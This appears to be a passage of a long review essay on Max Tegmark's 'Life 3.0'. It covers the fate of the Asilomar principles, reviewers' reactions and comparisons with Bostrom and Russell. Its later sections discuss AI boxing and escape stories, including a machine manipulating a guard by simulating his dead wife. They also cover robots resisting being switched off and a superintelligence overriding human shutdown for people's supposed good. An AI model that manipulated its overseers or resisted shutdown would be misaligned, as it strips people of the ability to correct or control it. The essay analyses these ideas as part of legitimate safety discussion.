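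Musk's own record is no better. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued in court that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he also admitted he didn't know what safety cards are, although xAI issues them. OpenAI's lawyer confronted him about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses".

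The signers may have been sincere in 2017. Suppose two companies each believe that their own system would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and their rival's a 20% chance. Both would prefer that nobody raced, but if the rival is going ahead anyway, each thinks the world is safer if it finishes first. Both can sincerely sign principle 5 and still race. To avoid this, each would need to verify that the other had stopped, and the principles offer no way to do that.

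The companies now say much the same. Anthropic's condition for a pause is that the other leading laboratories verifiably pause too, and OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a slowdown across the industry. The people principle 5 was meant for still hold the idea behind it, though none has acted on it alone.

Principle 22 has a mixed record. Companies are now using AI to speed up the development of better AI, which was still speculative in 2017. They have taken some precautions, such as Anthropic's early-warning threshold and METR's access to its data, but Anthropic chose the threshold itself and decided which evidence to redact. The principle calls for "strict safety and control measures" but doesn't define "strict", so whether these precautions meet it is open to interpretation.

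### Weapons and the state

Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, told FLI in 2017 that the arms race in autonomous weapons had already begun. He was less worried about clever machines than about "stupid AI" that couldn't tell soldiers from civilians. FLI has campaigned for a treaty ever since. In September 2026, more than nine years after Asilomar, it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others. Ministers and UN officials there called on states to start negotiating a binding agreement that November.

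Companies have since moved closer to the military. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar principles, announced Google's change in a blog post with James Manyika, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference. They cited global competition for leadership in AI. Neither change breaks principle 18, which concerns an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, not military work in general. But both companies removed limits they had set for themselves, and Google's reason was the kind of rivalry the principles were supposed to restrain.

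Anthropic is the main counterexample. It asked the Pentagon for assurances that nobody would use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court let the designation stand by two votes to one. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

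This dispute is evidence for both sides. A company held to limits much like those in the principles when doing so was expensive, which is more than the critics would have predicted. Yet the limits were only the company's own policy, and a government that disliked them could punish it for insisting on them. The epilogue says little about this possibility. Its heroes are researchers, donors and volunteers, and principle 3 describes governments as partners in a "constructive and healthy exchange". On that night in Napa, Page had worried that paranoia about AI might lead to a military takeover of it, whereas in 2026 the government punished a company for wanting to keep some safeguards.

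### From host to opponent

The Future of Life Institute's public statements show how much Tegmark's position has changed. The signature counts come from the institute, except the first, which Tegmark gives in the book.

| Date | What the statement asked for | Who would have to act | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI beneficial | Researchers and funders | More than 8,000 |
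| January 2017 | 23 principles for developing AI | Mainly developers | 5,720 |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories | 31,810 |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Governments | More than 106,000 |

The two later statements drew far more signatures than the first two, but they had less support from the people running AI companies. Research leaders from most of the big laboratories had endorsed the principles, but no chief executive of a leading AI company had signed the call for a ban when FLI published it.

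FLI's 2023 letter quotes Asilomar principle 20, which says that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. The letter states that this level of planning isn't happening, and that laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems their creators can't reliably control. The signers wanted governments to force the laboratories to pause if they wouldn't do so themselves. Musk signed, although he had set up xAI earlier the same month. No major laboratory announced a pause.

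A month later, Tegmark wrote more bluntly in a Time article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, that the industry had shown it couldn't regulate itself. He said it had done four things that people worried about an intelligence explosion had long advised against: teaching a powerful AI to write code, connecting it to the internet, letting outsiders build it into their own programs, and starting an arms race.

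The article undercuts *Life 3.0* in two places, though Tegmark doesn't present it as a correction. In the book's prelude, even a team that is secretly taking over the world keeps its AI off the internet for fear of what might happen. Real companies connected theirs within months of launch to make them more useful. The epilogue's hope also depends on researchers acting on what they had agreed about the dangers. Tegmark does warn in the book that in a polarised and chaotic world, teams racing to build AGI will feel more pressure to cut corners than to cooperate. He expected that a more harmonious society could prevent this.

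In 2024 Tegmark disputed the argument that democracies must build AGI before their rivals do, which Amodei, one of his guests at Asilomar, had supported. In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he called the race to AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, both sides lose no matter which one builds it first.

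This changes the problem of the two companies that each trust themselves more than their rival. If both thought disaster was almost certain whoever won, neither would have a reason to race, and they would hardly need a treaty. They race because they think they could probably keep control. Much of Tegmark's disagreement with the developers is therefore about how likely it is that anyone can control such a machine. That is a technical question, and 23 principles that people on both sides could sign could not settle it.

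Most of his newest allies are not AI developers. In March 2026 FLI announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, another set of shared principles. *Max Tegmark*, an online collection of news about him, reproduces the announcement, which describes a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups and a backlash against "Silicon Valley overreach". FLI had built its 2017 list around what AI developers would accept, whereas the new coalition formed partly in opposition to them. The declaration's name recalls Musk's reply to Page, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", which *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes.

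FLI says the Asilomar principles still guide its work, but Tegmark no longer relies on developers to follow them. When the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum in February 2026, he said people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. Those laws would have to come from the same government that was punishing Anthropic for asking for such limits.

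## How reviewers judged the book and how it is read beside harder ones

Most reviewers wrote within a few months of publication, long before anyone could know how the Asilomar principles would fare. They generally liked the book. Several compared it with a harder one, usually Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which covers much of the same ground for more patient readers.

### Who praised it, and for what

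Stuart Russell reviewed the book for Nature. Knopf's parent company, Penguin Random House, quotes him as calling it "far from the last word on AI and the future" but saying it gives a fascinating glimpse of the thinking required. Few people know the field better, so he would probably have objected to serious technical mistakes. But he was hardly neutral about the book's warnings. He and Tegmark had written the 2014 article that many newspapers rejected, and he had helped recruit the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference.

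Haym Hirsh, a computer scientist at Cornell University, reviewed *Life 3.0* for *Science* and called it "original, accessible, and provocative". In the passage that Penguin Random House quotes, he says it complements *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, on the economics of recent AI. He says it also complements Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which analyses in more detail how people might get from today's AI to AGI and beyond. Bostrom's own endorsement fits that comparison, since he praises Tegmark for presenting difficult topics in an unintimidating way.

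Journalists were at least as positive. In Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, the science writer Dan Falk warns that readers of Bostrom will find some of the material familiar, but he finds plenty that is new. He considers the book much more grounded than Tegmark's previous one, *Our Mathematical Universe*, which several reviewers had thought too speculative.

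Falk discusses at length a part of chapter 3 that most reviewers skip, on robot judges. Tegmark cites an Israeli study which found that judges give much harsher verdicts when they are hungry. A machine wouldn't get hungry, and it could read thousands of briefs in moments. But a program can pick up prejudices from its training data, and a 2016 study found that software for predicting reoffending was biased against African-Americans. Tegmark adds that a convicted person deserves a better explanation than that the system learned its decision from lots of data. He raised these problems years before most people had used such systems.

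Steven Poole reviewed the book for the Daily Telegraph, and TimesLIVE's *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots* (2017) reprints his review. He thought the book and *Superintelligence* stood out among current books on the future of AI, and he praised its clear definitions and its modesty. He questioned whether more work in ethics would tell anyone which values to give a machine, since people have never shared a single set of values. He also questioned whether people can predict a superintelligence any better than ants can predict people.

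The second doubt is more serious for the book than Poole suggests. If nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Tegmark's descriptions of life under one are guesswork. His best defence is the argument about subgoals, which doesn't depend on knowing the machine's ultimate goal. It gives reason to expect, in general, that the machine would protect itself and gather resources, but it doesn't support the details of the zoo or the benevolent dictator's party sector.

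The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed *Life 3.0* for the Guardian. Poole considered it more reliable than Harari's own *Homo Deus*. According to the extract on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, Harari found the book accessible and liked that it didn't push one agenda, but complained that it soon runs into the limits of political debate. In his view, philosophers could argue about consciousness for thousands of years without doing harm, but engineers may soon need an answer. His criticism is aimed more at politics than at Tegmark, but the epilogue does neglect the point that agreement among researchers doesn't settle what governments will do.

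### Complaints, tested against the text

Brian Keating, an astrophysicist at the University of California, San Diego, was more critical in his Physics Today review, *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* (Keating, 2018). He found the book's case for caution persuasive but objected that Tegmark defines life "rather narrowly". As Keating reads the definition, a bacterium might not obviously count as alive, while a thermostat should, because it processes information.

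Keating has this nearly backwards. In the extract that LibraryAware, a service for libraries, prints alongside several reviews, Tegmark says he wants to define life "very broadly". His definition includes a bacterium, because it copies itself, but not a thermostat. A better objection is that the definition is too broad. A computer virus that spreads between machines keeps its complexity and replicates, so it would count as alive. Little in the book depends on this, since a machine could be dangerous whether or not anyone called it alive.

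Keating also makes fun of labels such as Life 2.1 and asks whether Life 3.1 would differ from Life 3.1415. But the decimals are just an informal way to mark cases between the main stages, and they don't require measurement. He is also wrong to say that Tegmark suggests future AI will be immune to software bugs. Chapter 3 treats reliability as an unsolved research problem and divides it into verification, validation, security and control.

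His objections to the book's portrayal of people are stronger. He criticizes the "hagiography of Musk", the repeated appeals for money for the Future of Life Institute, and the number of photographs and guest lists from conferences. Musk had paid for the institute's first grants, and a reader could reasonably want a less admiring account of a donor. The institute in turn promoted the book. On 29 August 2017, the day the book came out in America, it released an interview with Tegmark about it, introduced with praise from Musk, Hawking and Kurzweil.

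Keating would have cut the guest lists to make the book lighter, but they have aged better than he could have expected. Several of the guests now run competing AI companies, and the lists show who was discussing safety together before the competition became so intense. The portrait of Musk has aged badly, because he later founded his own AI company and sued another.

Kirkus Reviews called the book "expert but often wildly speculative" and described Tegmark's solutions to "inevitable mass unemployment" as a stretch. "Inevitable" is the reviewer's word; Tegmark presents both economists who expect new jobs to replace the old ones and others who fear that machines will displace people as cars displaced horses. He advises children to choose careers that need social skills, creativity or work in unpredictable places, and discusses a basic income and cheap public services for people who can't find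 work.

The criticism is fair when applied to the career advice, at least as a remedy for mass unemployment. The advice could help one child, but if every child followed it, they would all compete for the same jobs. The criticism is less fair when applied to basic income. Governments already know how to send people money, and the hard part is getting the machines' owners to pay for it. Tegmark saw this difficulty. In the prelude, the Omega companies provide the equivalent of a basic income and gain enormous power by doing so.

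Natalie Browning, who reviewed the book for Library Journal, called it a must-read for people already immersed in technology but "not for the casual reader". Choice, a magazine for academic librarians, recommended it to graduate students, faculty and professionals, and its reviewer thought the summaries at the end of each chapter were superb. LibraryAware prints both reviews.

A reviewer in Humanist Perspectives who describes himself as "equation-illiterate" found the book easily accessible, but a critic in Postnormal Times' *Thinking about Max Tegmark's Life 3.0* agreed with Browning and thought it might be hard to get into for the people who most need to read it. That critic also accuses Tegmark of having no interest in philosophy, which is hard to reconcile with the book's chapter on consciousness and its several pages on the ethics of owning a machine that can suffer.

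Much of the disagreement probably comes from chapter 6, which covers ways an advanced civilisation could get energy out of matter, from shells built around stars to spinning black holes. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the energy in its mass, while a spinning black hole could in principle yield up to 29%. Tom Johnson (2026), a technical writer who runs a reading group called the AI Book Club, admits in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'* that he temporarily lost sight of Tegmark's purpose here. In the recording of the group's discussion, another member says he skimmed the physics because his brain hurt. A casual reader can skip the chapter and still follow everything in the book about AI on Earth, but would miss Tegmark's reason for thinking that so much is at stake.

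Johnson also objects that the premise is too much like science fiction. He thinks the book defines superintelligence as the power to rearrange atoms at will, but Tegmark defines it by what a mind can do compared with a human one, and Prometheus takes over the world with cartoons, patents and schools. The mistake is easy to make because the title refers to life that designs its own hardware, and chapter 6 takes that idea as far as physics allows.

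### Sales and endorsements

The book sold well at once, though more briefly than the biggest bestsellers. LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2017) lists it at number 11 on 17 September, based on sales in the week ending 2 September. It fell to number 15 the following week and then dropped off the list, although it also appeared on the newspaper's business lists for September and October. The American Booksellers Association (2017), which represents independent bookshops, ranked it number 34 on an extended list of 6 September. These lists don't give sales figures.

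Praise from famous readers helped the book. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk warns AI will be 'best or worst thing for humanity'* (2017) reports that Musk recommended it on Twitter on 29 August as "worth reading". According to The Independent, Barack Obama named it among his favourite books of 2018. Penguin, the British publisher, calls it an international bestseller and says that the Telegraph and The Times each chose it as a book of the year.

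People have kept reading the book. A Goodreads page for the Turkish edition shows 27,655 ratings and more than 2,500 reviews. The ratings average almost exactly four stars out of five, and about 74% are four or five stars. People usually choose books they expect to like, so the ratings are better evidence of lasting interest than of quality.

The endorsements on the publisher's page are less independent than they look. Wiggers (2018) notes in *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence* that Musk was a major donor to the institute. Jaan Tallinn co-founded it, Hawking had written with Tegmark, and Brynjolfsson spoke at Asilomar. Publishers usually ask an author's friends for such quotations, and Tegmark's included some of the best-informed people available. But they had mostly made up their minds about AI before they read the book. Obama's choice and the reviews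 by Falk and Poole are better evidence that it could win over outsiders.

### What a beginner gets, and what is missing

Tegmark defines life, intelligence and consciousness early, in terms broad enough to apply to machines, so newcomers have a vocabulary before he asks for their opinion. He also corrects popular mistakes, such as the fear of robots with red eyes. His comparisons are memorable. He likens someone who assumes a superintelligence will share our tastes to a mouse that builds a human-level AI and expects it to make cities out of cheese. In a passage that Johnson quotes, a four-year-old imagines that when she grows up and gets much smarter, she will build a gigantic gingerbread house and eat sweets in it all day.

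The book also covers an unusual range, including sentencing software, jobs, several pleasant futures and the physics of computation. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020), a review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, unfairly describes *Life 3.0* in passing as mostly about ways in which a superintelligence might be horrible to us. Kanta Dihal, a Cambridge researcher who studies how people imagine intelligent machines, has a stronger point about the whole genre, which she thinks has too many authors writing about superintelligence and too few about problems such as algorithmic injustice. Tegmark gives the near future one chapter out of eight.

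Dihal also thought superintelligence was a much smaller risk in the lifetimes of her generation's children than a catastrophic climate or a world war. Her comparison looks weaker now than it did in 2020. Poole returned to the subject in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* (2019) and wrote that the best AI could do little more than beat people at chess or match them at reading some medical scans. That remark also looks weaker now. Readers who found Tegmark's subject remote in 2017 shared that view with reasonable critics, but much of what they relied on has since changed.

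The book's main gap is today's technology. Chapter 2 explains neural networks and how they learn, but a beginner won't find out how a chatbot works, why it sometimes makes things up or how companies train it to behave. Impett complained in 2017 or soon after that the book says too little about machine-learning systems and their role in the economy. The economic omission is now more serious, since a good recent article can explain the engineering. By the end of the epilogue, a reader has met many individual donors and researchers but learned little about investors or what a company owes them.

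Derek Sivers, who publishes notes on his reading, gives the book seven out of ten and suggests that beginners start with *Surviving AI*, a shorter introduction by Calum Chace. He treats *Life 3.0* as the deep dive. People who have already read Bostrom usually say the opposite, and a 2018 review on the Timeteam blog complains that Bostrom had already covered much of the material. Both reactions make sense because the book is of middling difficulty.

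### Chapter 4 and *Superintelligence*

While Tegmark tells a story about a fast takeoff in Chapter 4, Bostrom gives a way to reason about one. He treats the speed at which a machine's intelligence grows as "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort going into improving the machine, divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the machine is to improve.

If the machine does all the work itself, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, growth is then exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and the machine improves at a constant rate, with no explosion. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows down. Good's 1965 argument is only about effort, while the recent dispute over whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration is largely about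 recalcitrance.

Bostrom is also more systematic about control. He separates methods that limit what a machine can do from methods that shape its goals. The first group includes boxing, keeping the machine weak, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. Tegmark concentrates on boxing and illustrates its weakness with vivid escape stories. In one, Prometheus simulates a team member's dead wife to win him over. Bostrom makes the general point that a box with human guards is only as secure as the guards. Readers who start with Tegmark will remember why boxing might fail, and can then turn to Bostrom for the alternatives.

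### One argument in two books: the off switch

Johnson says that anyone who reads only one chapter of *Life 3.0* should read chapter 7. Tegmark begins it by drawing on the physics of his MIT colleague Jeremy England, which Falk describes as still controversial, to suggest that matter tends to organise itself in ways that extract energy from its surroundings and disperse it as heat. Living things do this well, and they do more of it by copying themselves. This might explain how goals arose in nature, but it is little help in predicting a machine's goals, because people choose the first one.

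The part about machines pairs naturally with Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Dihal calls that book practical and down-to-earth, and says it has one of the clearest explanations of AI's underlying concepts. Russell helped to pioneer inverse reinforcement learning, which Tegmark illustrates with his firefighter example.

Tegmark and Russell both discuss why a machine might stop people from switching it off. Tegmark's example is the robot that has to survive to save sheep. Russell makes the point more briefly, saying that a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is dead.

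Russell then points out that the argument assumes the machine knows exactly what it is supposed to achieve. In his alternative, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and it starts out unsure what they are. In his example, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie considers the booking equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to +60.

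| What Robbie does | Average value to Harriet |
|---|---|
| Books the hotel at once | +10 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the booking and lets Harriet switch it off | +18 |

The last figure is an average over two cases. The booking has a 60% chance of being worth more than zero, and when it is, it is worth 30 on average. In the other 40% of cases, Harriet switches Robbie off and the result is zero. This gives 0.6 × 30, or 18. Robbie therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, because if Harriet uses it, she prevents a mistake that Robbie would not want to make either.

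If *u* is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth the average of the larger of *u* and zero. That is never less than Robbie would get by acting at once or by switching itself off. This argument improves on the one in *Life 3.0* because it describes a machine that has a goal and still accepts being switched off.

The result depends on Harriet choosing well. If she chooses wrongly a fraction *p* of the time, whatever the booking is worth, then waiting is worth 18 − 26*p*. That is better than booking at once only if she is wrong less than about 31% of the time. A superintelligence might think people are wrong more often than that about complicated decisions, and conclude that it should ignore the switch for their own good.

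Robbie also loses its reason to wait as it becomes more certain. If it learned that the booking was worth between +5 and +15, asking would gain nothing, and if asking caused even a small delay, going ahead would be better. That is fine if Robbie is right, but if its designers had given it a mistaken idea of how preferences relate to behaviour, it could become confident of something false and stop listening. The example also has only one owner, so it doesn't answer Poole's doubt about people who want different things.

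Tegmark's question about the robot built by ants also remains open. Russell's machine has to keep trying to satisfy human preferences as it becomes far more intelligent than humans, and its uncertainty about those preferences doesn't guarantee that it will. Russell improves on Tegmark's account of how a machine should adopt human goals, but leaves much of the problem of retaining them unsolved. This is easier to notice after reading *Life 3.0*, because Tegmark separates the two problems.

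### Chapter 8 and the science of consciousness

Reviewers disagree most about the chapter on consciousness. Kirkus singled it out as good popular science, and Falk called its survey of theories remarkably thorough. Hughey, a professor at Western Kentucky University who reviewed the book for a local newspaper, named it as one of his favourites. The Timeteam reviewer thought it added nothing to the work of Christof Koch, Giulio Tononi and Daniel Dennett, all of whom Tegmark cites. These verdicts are compatible because a survey can be useful without being original.

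One dispute in the chapter bears on the twelve futures. Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a whole that is more than their sum. On this theory, today's digital computers have almost no consciousness because of how their circuits connect, even when they run a perfect simulation of someone's brain. An upload would talk like the original person but feel nothing, and a captive superintelligence on ordinary chips could not suffer.

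Tegmark reports an objection to Tononi's theory from the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. In their thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with digital parts that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If Tononi is right, the person's experience must fade or vanish at some point, yet they would keep insisting that nothing had happened. Many people find this hard to believe, but that doesn't refute the theory, because someone without experience could make the same reports.

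Koch and Tononi's own work is the natural next step for readers who want to know what such a theory predicts about brains. Dennett is a useful opponent for both them and Tegmark, because he argued for decades that once scientists have explained everything a brain does, including why people are so sure they have private experiences, no mystery remains. Tegmark's summary prepares readers for these books but can't replace them. *Life 3.0, by Max Tegmark*, a summary of his book on the Mountain Beltway blog, explains that he discusses consciousness because there can be no happiness without it.

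### In classes and book clubs

Teachers and reading groups use the book mainly to start discussion. WEA Sydney, an adult-education college, pairs it with Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* in a session of quizzes and group activities on AI futures, and participants don't have to read either book beforehand. The format suits *Life 3.0* because its twelve futures work well as prompts for people who have only just heard of them.

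University philosophy courses can assign harder reading. *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, a course listed on the philosopher John Beverley's website, covers existential risk with Chalmers's paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" and Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". Each paper develops one argument at length, so students can challenge its premises more easily than they could with a book that surveys many positions and endorses few of them. One syllabus and one evening class are too little evidence to establish how widely teachers use *Life 3.0*, but they illustrate the different purposes that an overview and a paper can serve.

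Johnson's club read Life 3.0 in May 2026. Only three people took part, and all were more or less undecided, though one decided it deserved a thumbs up. Another said it must have been great in 2017, but he now found it overwhelming, even with its headings and summaries. The group wanted more on jobs, cybersecurity and the race between companies. Johnson still thought the book's questions about self-improving machines and their goals were highly relevant.

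He compares it with a newer book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both include a story in which an AI gains power by indirect and partly economic means. In Tegmark's main version people stay in charge of the machine, while in the newer book the machine acts for itself and humanity dies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for one conclusion, that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their book is the better first read for a newcomer who wants the current case for a ban, while Tegmark's offers more to one who hasn't yet decided what sort of future to hope for.
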